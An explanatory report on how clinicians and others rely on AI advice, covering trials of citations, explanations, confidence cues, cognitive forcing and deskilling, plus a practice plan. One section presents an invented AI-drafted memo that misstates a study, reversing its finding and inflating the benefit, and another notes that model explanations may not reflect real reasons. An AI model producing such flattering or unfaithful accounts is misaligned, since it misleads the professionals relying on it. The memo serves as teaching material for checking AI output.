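Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. No group had the passages without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from reading the passages or from taking a second look.

Chanda and colleagues used two measures to separate good reliance from bad. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of a physician's errors that she corrected when the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of her correct answers that she kept when the AI was wrong.

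relative AI reliance = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

relative self-reliance = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

Ideally both would be 100%. A physician who accepted every answer would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one who ignored the AI would score the reverse. These physicians neither accepted every answer nor ignored the AI.

The two percentages are almost equal, but the physicians passed up 61 chances to correct themselves and gave up only 17 right answers because of bad advice. In the 219 cases where only the physician or only the AI was right at first, the AI was right 171 times (78%) and the physicians ended up right 141 times (64%). As in several of the clinical studies of overrides, they would have done better by accepting every AI answer. They therefore needed help accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad advice.

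### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The physicians' behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one cited passage supported the AI's answer.

| | Physician wrong at first, AI right: switched to the right answer | Physician right at first, AI wrong: kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| **A citation seemed to support the AI** | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
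| **No citation seemed to support it** | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the AI's answer was wrong, no passage could have established it. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage could be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question. Physicians who mistook such a passage for support gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

The citations may not have caused all of this association. The researchers relied on the physicians' own ratings of the citations rather than assigning good and bad ones at random, and a physician who already doubted her answer may have been more likely both to see support for the AI's answer and to switch to it. The numbers are also small, so self-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53% when the citations seemed to support the AI's answer, and from 79% to 100% when they did not.

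The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. When most of the physicians rating a question saw support for CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. In the table's top row, the AI was right in 121 of 144 cases, and the physicians ended up right in 101. If they had been as sceptical there as in the bottom row, they would have been right in only about 62. Telling physicians to distrust citations in general would therefore do more harm than good. They need to distinguish passages that prove the answer from passages that are only about the same subject.

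### The case for an AI that shows its reasons

A citation is one kind of reason an AI can give for its answer. In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026) argue that medical AI systems should show how they arrived at their recommendations so that doctors can weigh the reasons and learn from them.

Lim and colleagues' main example is a doctor who plans to give a patient treatment X, but an opaque AI with a better record than hers recommends treatment Y. If she keeps to X, she knowingly does what is probably worse for the patient. But switching to Y means abandoning her own judgment without knowing what was wrong with it, which they regard as a loss of integrity. She may also be tempted to make up an explanation for Y, deceiving both herself and the patient.

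Now suppose she can see that the AI gave weight to the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this and learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic predisposition to a disease she had overlooked. She switches to Y and knows why. If she had simply deferred to the AI, she would have given the same treatment but learned nothing that could help her with the next patient. And if the AI's link between ethnicity and the disease were mistaken, she might have spotted this and kept to X.

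An AI's reasons can also help when it agrees with the professional. In another of their examples, a nurse senses that a patient who is struggling to breathe is in cardiac arrest but can't say why. The AI agrees and points to a particular breathing pattern, which the nurse can look for in future. Lim and colleagues expect this kind of learning to preserve skill and make people less likely to accept an AI's answers uncritically.

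Lim and colleagues explain well why engagement is worth having, but their argument covers fewer systems than it might seem to. They count an AI as transparent only if it is simple enough for people to see how it works, or if it is complex but paired with a second model that closely approximates it. They accept that close approximations may be impossible for the most capable systems, and that a hospital might reasonably prefer an opaque AI if it is more accurate.

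### Whether explanations help experts catch errors

Trials of AI explanations have had mixed results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced its prediction, they reached 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance.

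Dermatologists have had somewhat better results with an AI that explains its melanoma diagnoses much as a dermatologist would. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), the explanations made clinicians trust the AI more and feel surer of their diagnoses, but did not make them significantly more accurate. This is a concern because extra confidence without extra accuracy makes errors harder to catch. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), however, 76 participants diagnosed more accurately with the explanations than with the AI's predictions alone.

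Explanations may also fail when the AI is wrong, which is when clinicians most need them. Bokov and colleagues cite an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Lim and colleagues reply that clinicians need explanations designed for them and training in how to use them. They may be right, but the physicians in the Pakistani trial had been trained to evaluate AI output critically and still lost 14 points. Their course covered language models in general, so training on a particular kind of explanation might work better.

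In the most encouraging trial, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. Some worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

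Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify the AI's errors, but their figures give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw the reasoning and 30.6% of the time if they saw the standard output. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% with the standard output). An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all three forms of output were equally right or equally wrong. The reasoning may well have helped radiologists accept more good advice, which is valuable, but it didn't make them better at rejecting bad advice.

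The list of five diagnoses was harmful here. When its top diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed that diagnosis 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking about what it leaves out.

An expert's knowledge seems to offer some protection against the AI's errors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article by Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI for skin diagnosis. For laypeople, written explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI argued convincingly for a wrong diagnosis, while medical students were more easily misled. However, the physicians also deferred to the AI noticeably more when they saw its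 answer and explanation before making their own judgment.

The effort of checking may explain much of this variation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task unaided. A lawyer can quickly compare a quoted clause with the contract, but a dermatologist who sees a highlighted patch on a photograph still has the original task of deciding whether the patch is malignant.

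### Reasons that may not be the real ones

The reasons a language model gives for an answer may not reflect how it reached that answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) discusses the "chain of thought", the intermediate text a model generates before its final answer. This text often improves the answer, but users may not see all of it, because some products show only a summary written by a smaller model. Lack and colleagues worry that this text looks like human deliberation and invites people to defer to the model. They think users should be actively discouraged from asking a model for its reasons.

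Lim and colleagues have a similar concern about using a second AI to write justifications for the first one's recommendations. They compare this arrangement to a doctor hiring a skilled rhetorician to defend all her decisions. The rhetorician could make a convincing case for a bad decision too, so hearing one wouldn't help patients judge whether a decision was good.

As with agreement between experts, an AI's argument is evidence for a diagnosis only if the AI is more likely to produce such a good argument when the diagnosis is right than when it is wrong. Bokov and colleagues mention a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained substantial errors.

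An AI's reasons are still worth reading, because they can contain relevant facts that an expert can check. If a model's reasons include the patient's use of a drug that can darken the skin, the dermatologist can check the drug chart and look up the side effect. Both facts, if true, bear on the diagnosis, whether or not the model used them. The doctor who learned about the genetic disposition would have benefited in the same way from an invented justification that contained the same fact.

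An AI's explanation may not give the real reasons for its answer, so checking the explanation can miss a mistake. A model might call a lesion harmless because of a flaw in the photograph, then write a sensible paragraph about the lesion's regular border. A doctor could confirm every statement in that paragraph and never discover the problem. She should therefore treat the explanation as a list of claims to check, and use the AI's test record to judge how often it is right.

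### Making people think before they accept an answer

One remedy for accepting an AI's answers too readily is *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think first. It comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or pause to consider another diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted it for AI advice. They suspected that people develop general rules of thumb about when to follow the AI and rarely analyse each recommendation and its explanation, in which case the explanation won't help them.

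Cognitive forcing can mean asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, or withholding some information they would otherwise receive. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs, which reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*.

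Ghosh and colleagues' own experiment used longer documents. They recruited 214 people online and showed them five plans and drafts written by GPT-4o, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. A second had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

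People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. Those two groups differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the people who had no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks found that the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than people with no questions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for either kind of question. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so asking staff which method they prefer is a poor way for a manager to choose one.

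*AI Watchdog* also mentions an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased advice, and they worked worst for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Violence is hard for anyone to predict, so thinking harder may not have shown the participants what was wrong with the advice.

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. In the study, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network, and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Both tasks have answers that are easy to check once someone points them out, which fits the finding about effort.

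Having professionals judge the case before they see the AI's answer is the simplest form of forcing, and probably the best supported for them. The Columbia study suggests this reduces deference to the AI even among physicians. Extra questions can easily become another form to click through. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

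### Confidence signals and careful wording

No professional can check everything with equal care, so it helps to know which answers are most likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 50 of which are wrong, and marks 200 of them as uncertain. If 30 of the errors are among those 200, then 15% of the marked answers are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the others. A professional who checks only the marked answers could find up to 60% of the errors with a fifth of the work. However, the other 20 errors are among the answers that look safe, and she is now less likely to notice them.

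Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a signal of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The design resembled the earlier trial, with 72 physicians trained in using AI, six vignettes and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received recommendations with planted errors in three cases. One group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to set realistic expectations. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three language models from different families and shown as a number and a traffic light.

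According to the trial's registration, reproduced in Syfrah (2026), the light was red if the rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Even a green light came with a warning to remain careful.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9), a useful gain for something that takes a few seconds to read. The evidence is also better than for most remedies, because the participants were physicians and the researchers assigned the cues at random. The trial can't show which of the two cues helped, since every physician in the group saw both.

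The signal may also work less well on errors that AI systems make by themselves. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so a panel of other models had a good chance of detecting them. When a model makes its own mistake, the panel may make the same one, because models' errors tend to be similar. If all the models make the same mistake, the signal would be green and the physician would have less reason to look closely. Before using such a signal, a hospital should measure how many of the AI's own errors appear under each colour.

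The AI's wording can also affect how people respond. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read about people in a mental health crisis and decided whether to call medical help or the police. Without AI, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased AI told them what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions remained unbiased when the same AI only flagged a feature of the situation.

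This is good evidence for having the AI describe a finding ("irregular border at the upper edge") rather than issue an instruction ("discharge"). But people in that experiment did well by disregarding the AI. If a flag is easy to disregard, people may also disregard good advice, and the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study already missed many chances to correct themselves.

The experiment did not test phrases such as "possibly" or "I am not sure". These can help readers decide which answers to check only if the AI uses them more often when it is wrong. A hospital can find out whether it does by comparing the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers in its validation test.

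### Checking an AI-drafted memo

Much of what professionals now check is a page or two of prose with citations, and there is no traffic light for that. Suppose a dermatologist has to advise her department on whether to buy an assistant that cites its sources. She asks an AI for a memo, and it drafts one recommending the purchase based on Chanda and colleagues' study. The memo below is invented, but the study's figures are real.

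Before reading the memo, she writes down what she needs to know to decide: how often the assistant is wrong, whether her colleagues would notice when it is, and whether it works on patients like theirs.

**List the claims on which the conclusion depends.** For each claim, she asks whether the recommendation would still stand if the claim were false. The memo mentions that the physicians came from 21 countries, which makes no difference. Four claims do matter:

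1. In a controlled trial, the assistant raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.
2. Physicians introduced only 23 errors in 736 decisions, so the risk from wrong advice is about 3%.
3. Seeing the sources helps physicians reject wrong advice.
4. With 12,000 consultations a year, the department would avoid about 1,400 errors.

**Opening each source.** According to Lack and colleagues, fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check it against its source. The physicians who rated CORA's citations judged that only 61% of the individual passages supported its answer. The dermatologist looks for the sentence or table that establishes each claim, because a paper can be on the right subject without supporting the claim.

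Claim 1 gives the right figures but describes the study wrongly. Every physician answered alone and then with the assistant, so there was no control group. Claim 3 reverses the paper's finding that physicians were worse at rejecting wrong advice when a citation seemed to support it. A reader who knew only that the paper was about citations and physicians' accuracy could easily have missed that error.

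The study found that, of 736 answers, 498 stayed right, 110 changed from wrong to right, 23 changed from right to wrong and 105 stayed wrong. Accuracy was therefore (498 + 23) / 736 = 70.8% before and (498 + 110) / 736 = 82.6% afterwards, so the figures in claim 1 are correct.

The 3% in claim 2 is also correct arithmetic (23 / 736), but it is the wrong measure because most of the 736 decisions did not involve wrong advice. In the 48 cases where the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times, or 35%. In the other six of the 23 cases, physicians apparently abandoned a right answer even though the AI agreed with it. These may have been slips, and they don't affect the decision, but she notes them.

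Claim 4 multiplies the 11.8-point gain by 12,000 cases a year to get 1,416 prevented errors. This assumes that the department's dermatologists are wrong about 29% of the time, as the physicians were on the test questions. If they are wrong about 10% of the time, they make only 1,200 errors a year, so the assistant could not prevent 1,400. In the study, physicians corrected 110 of 215 wrong answers (51%) and changed 23 of 521 right answers to wrong ones (4.4%). At the same rates, the department would correct about 614 errors and introduce about 477, for a net gain of about 137, roughly a tenth of the memo's figure. If the dermatologists' error rate were slightly below 10%, there would be no net gain.

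**Looking for what is missing** is the hardest step, because a well-written page can leave things out without any visible gap. Her own list of questions helps. The memo doesn't cover how the assistant performs when it can't find a good source. In the paper, Chanda and colleagues used only the questions for which the system rated its evidence as sufficient, which was 2,207 of 4,855, or 45%. Her department's patients would not be selected this way. The memo also omits that the questions were multiple-choice and that nobody compared using the assistant with simply reading the guidelines.

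She should also search for studies that the AI did not cite. Lack and colleagues point out that a model that summarises articles does not verify that they are true or find the ones that are missing. A search for trials in which AI advice misled physicians would turn up the Pakistani trial, for example. She should search herself, or ask a colleague or a different AI for the best case against buying the assistant and check those sources too.

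**Record what was not checked.** She changes the recommendation from buying the assistant to testing it on the department's own cases, and adds a dated note under her name:

- Checked against the paper: all four claims, the accuracy figures and the counts of changed answers.
- Estimated, not measured: the department's 10% error rate.
- Not checked: the study's raw data, the six unexplained changes, the price, and whether the version on sale is the one in the study.

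With this note, the head of department can see that the forecast depends mainly on an error rate that nobody has measured. If the department's true rate is 20%, the same calculation shows a net reduction of about 800 errors a year, and the purchase looks much better.

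## Keeping experts' skills and training newcomers

The dermatologist could correct that memo because she already knew how to read a clinical study. She had learned to do that, and to read lesions, through repeated practice. Besides deskilling experts, AI may keep newcomers from ever acquiring such skills, which Ke and colleagues (2026) call "never-skilling" in an article on medical education.

An expert who has lost a skill may only need practice, while a newcomer needs teaching. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports an American survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Few studies have tested whether this happens, and their results conflict. There is better evidence that AI can stop newcomers from learning.

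### Experienced doctors before and after AI

The best-known study of deskilling is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered 19 doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Each had performed more than 2,000, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas more often prevent more cancers.

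At the end of 2021 the doctors' four centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

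The study cannot show that AI caused the fall, because other changes over those months could also have lowered the rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for people on their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Some of the fall may also have been due to chance. The centre with the highest initial rate (39.7%) had the largest fall (12.1 points), and exceptionally good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

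Studying similar centres that did not introduce AI would have helped show how much of the 6-point fall was due to AI. If the rate at those centres had fallen by 4 points over the same months, for example, AI could explain only about 2 of the 6 points.

One of the study's figures also makes the cause uncertain. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. The difference could be due to chance. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues favour the last explanation, and suggest that some trials have exaggerated the benefits of AI because they compared it with doctors whom AI had already made worse.

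Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost an ability. Three months is a short time to lose skills built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI, as if they were waiting for it to mark something. Doctors could probably correct such a habit faster than they could relearn a skill. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for proper trials.

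The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill through AI. Two later publications offer evidence against such a loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied about 5,000 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian doctors performed before AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did no better or worse after AI than before it.

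This is reassuring, but it does not rule out deskilling. The experienced doctors' results are uncertain enough that their true rate could have fallen to about 23%, a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also had no comparison group. Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors after AI was no longer available, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Both results could be right if AI makes doctors less watchful only while they are used to having it.

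Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients kept improving in colonoscopies without AI, and the others did not get significantly worse. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* considers this robust evidence against deskilling, but acknowledges that the study covered a single centre and its research team included developers of the AI. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore possible but unproven.

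### Accountants who forgot a routine task

A loss of skill can stay hidden for much longer than three months. For over a decade, accountants at a Finnish IT company used a program that automated the accounting for fixed assets, such as equipment kept for years and gradually written off. In 2015 the company decided to replace it with a more general system, and the accountants had to calculate the write-offs themselves in spreadsheets. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues conducted 18 interviews at the company and its former software supplier for *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), and concluded that the accountants had lost some of their expertise. Lenharo writes that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

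*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the case, describes how this happened. As the accountants came to rely on the program, they assumed all was well. They paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own knowledge and assessed its output less carefully, which made them more dependent on it. One accountant said that people with an automated system don't really start to "contemplate the deep origin of things". While the program worked, staff and managers had little reason to notice the loss of skill. Yet accountants can be legally responsible for the tax reports they prepare, so they were answering for work they no longer fully understood.

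The program was older, non-AI software, and the evidence comes from interviews at one company. Nobody tested the accountants before the change, so the study cannot show how much they had forgotten. It is better evidence that a company can overlook such a loss until the automation is gone. The Polish centres would have been in the same position if their AI had been on every day.

### What newcomers fail to learn

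In one randomised experiment on newcomers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. They were new to Trio, but most had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

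The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. They were not significantly faster on average, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how.

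Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers with AI and found six ways of using it:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
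| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people who used AI in the last three ways averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able from the start. The table still gives reason not to judge engagement by activity, because the programmers who went back and forth with the AI over errors spent the most time and learned the least.

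Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on much simpler tasks after losing access to AI than people who had never had it. In three online experiments of about 15 minutes each, 1,222 people worked on fractions or reading comprehension. Some could ask an AI for answers during the first part, then lost it without warning. In the first experiment, those who had used AI solved 57% of the remaining fraction problems, compared with 74% for those who had never had it. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. To fix this, the researchers tested participants in the second experiment before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In the reading comprehension experiment,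 the scores were 76% and 89%.

The people who had used AI also skipped more problems, although in the second experiment the difference could have been due to chance. Most of the harm was among the 61% of AI users in that experiment who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Again, participants chose how to use the AI.

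These adults had learned fractions long ago, and a few minutes with an AI cannot have erased that knowledge. They more likely tried less hard once the help ended, particularly since their pay did not depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately afterwards and do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or builds up over months. Their experiments are therefore weak evidence about professional training, but they suggest that even brief help can make people less willing to struggle with a problem.

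In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment that studied high-school students' learning over a longer period. Students who practised mathematics with an open chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. They did not realise that they had learned less. Other students used a tutor version that gave hints but withheld full solutions, which avoided most or all of the loss. Liu and colleagues describe the harm as partly mitigated, while other researchers describe it as prevented. This comparison between chatbots is better evidence than the programmers' habits, because the students did not choose which chatbot they received.

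### When people learn with AI

AI does not always reduce learning. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which an AI tutor that followed good teaching practice taught students more than active learning in class did, and in which AI-written mathematics hints worked about as well as human tutors' hints. It also cites a meta-analysis of coding studies, in which generative AI made people more productive but had no significant effect on what they learned. In cancer prevention, the less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths while they had AI, and afterwards they were at least not clearly worse than before.

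The results depend largely on which part of the work the learner hands over to the AI. A trainee who asks why an irregular border suggests melanoma still has to examine the lesion. If she asks for the diagnosis, she misses the chance to practice making it. This would explain why hints and explanations did less harm than complete answers, even when all the answers were correct.

An employer could therefore withhold answers from trainees, but Maier and colleagues warn that this can demotivate weaker learners and that people find ways around it. They tested whether learners would use AI more sensibly if they noticed how much work they were handing over to it. In their experiment, 704 people practised fractions and then took a test without AI. Those who practised with an AI assistant received only guidance unless they asked for the answer. Between problems, some of them saw *metacognitive feedback*,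 a message that described how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skills, and asked them to reflect on what they understood. Others could earn ten points for a correct answer without AI or with only general guidance, but only one point if they had requested the complete answer.

The feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer. Someone who would otherwise have asked on 40% of problems would ask on about 24%. The feedback also raised the odds of success on the test by about half, which would take someone from 60% correct to about 69%. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome. Telling people what they are handing over therefore looks more promising than rewarding them for independence. But fractions are very different from medicine or law, and a professional who sees the same message every day may stop reading it.

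### Skills that people can safely lose

Some skills are not worth keeping. Many people have become worse at finding their way without satellite navigation since they began using it, but most of them rarely suffer for it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues add the examples of cursive handwriting and changing gears by hand, and point out that maintaining an obsolete skill takes time people could spend learning a useful one.

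van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, apply this argument to its doctors. With an AI to spot growths, a doctor might pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilot. In their view, it becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need when the AI is missing or misleading. That is a sensible condition, but there is no evidence yet that the Polish doctors became better at anything else.

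A profession can decide whether to keep a skill by asking three questions:

1. Do people need it to catch the AI's errors?
2. Do they need it when the AI is unavailable?
3. Do they need it to produce the answers against which someone validates the AI?

If any answer is yes, somebody has to keep the skill. Most drivers would answer no to all three questions about map reading. They can see that a road is closed without a map, they can ask for directions if the signal fails, and other people survey the roads. A mountain rescuer would answer yes to the second question, and so would the Finnish accountants, who lost their program when their employer replaced it. The accountants also needed to understand the calculations to check a tax report they were responsible for.

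For reading skin lesions, the answer to all three questions is currently yes. The first answer could change if the AI became so accurate that a dermatologist's overrides introduced more errors than they corrected. She would then no longer need the skill to check the AI's labels, but the hospital would still need it for validation, at least where a biopsy could not settle the diagnosis.

It helps to ask the questions about individual parts of a skill, because some matter more than others. Shen and Tamkin expect that programmers will need to find errors, read code and understand the ideas behind it more than they need to remember the exact form of a command, which an AI can supply. A dermatologist might likewise stop memorising drug doses that she can look up, but keep practising how to tell a melanoma from a keratosis.

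The questions also help decide how many people need the skill. Everyone who checks the AI's answers needs enough of it to recognise mistakes. In case the AI fails, a hospital needs enough skilled people on duty to handle the cases that cannot wait. A clinic can postpone routine appointments for a day, but a doctor in the middle of a colonoscopy has to carry on without the AI. Validation may need only a small panel of experts, but the panel has to replace members who retire, so some newcomers must still learn the skill thoroughly.

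### A practice plan

Suppose a department of 12 dermatologists and a few trainees wants to keep the ability to diagnose lesions unaided. It could have everyone attempt some cases before seeing the AI's answer, hold sessions without AI, rotate people through work without AI, and withhold AI answers from trainees for a time. It does not need to use all four with everyone. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now", so the department should treat any plan as provisional.

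**Attempting a case before getting help** fits most easily into normal work. If a dermatologist sees 300 cases a month and spends an extra minute on each to record her own diagnosis first, that adds five hours a month. Doing this for a fifth of the cases takes one hour, and the software should choose them so that she cannot pick the easy ones. The experiment with the mathematics tutor, which left students to work out the answers, provides reasonable indirect support for using this practice with newcomers. Nobody has shown that it preserves an expert's skill over several years.

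**Unaided sessions** are more demanding. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend the same for trainees. The idea comes largely from fields such as aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. Pilots' experience is a good reason to take the problem seriously, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many hours of practice a dermatologist needs.

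The Polish study is also a reason for caution about relying only on switching the AI off. In the three months after AI was introduced, the doctors performed 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more unaided work than most practice plans would provide, but their detection rate without AI was still lower than before. If AI caused the fall, regular work without it was not enough to prevent it. Practice sessions without AI may work better if people find out soon afterwards what they missed, since doctors often don't find this out in routine colonoscopy.

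The department could therefore use stored photographs of lesions with known biopsy results. Each dermatologist might diagnose 20 a month at two minutes each, then spend 20 minutes studying her mistakes. This would take an hour a month and put no patient at risk. If the photographs are also part of the hospital's next validation test, the results would also show where the clinicians and the AI make the same errors. The software should block the AI during the session, because telling dermatologists not to use it may not be enough. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about 35% and 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

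In **rotation**, a few people at a time work without AI for a longer period, perhaps a month each year. It suits skills that only part of the department has to keep, such as those needed for a validation panel or an emergency rota. It is also the best choice where the AI handles whole cases alone, because nobody practises on those cases in ordinary work. In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors who returned to unaided work after a period with AI did about as well as before, which slightly supports rotation. But no trial has compared rotation with continuous use of AI.

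Rotating doctors off the AI can harm patients if the AI is much better than the doctors. In Norway the AI did not help experienced doctors find more growths, so a month without it would probably have done their patients little harm. Where an AI does improve experts' results, the department should prefer practice on stored cases, or let the AI check each case after the dermatologist has made her diagnosis and before the patient leaves.

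In a **protected training period**, newcomers first diagnose cases without AI answers, under a supervisor who corrects them, and start using the AI once they are competent. They can still ask an AI to explain a concept, since the programmers who did this and solved their own errors scored about as well as those without AI. The randomised experiments support limiting AI answers while people learn, but none followed professionals through years of training. The Norwegian trial doesn't fill this gap, because even its least experienced doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

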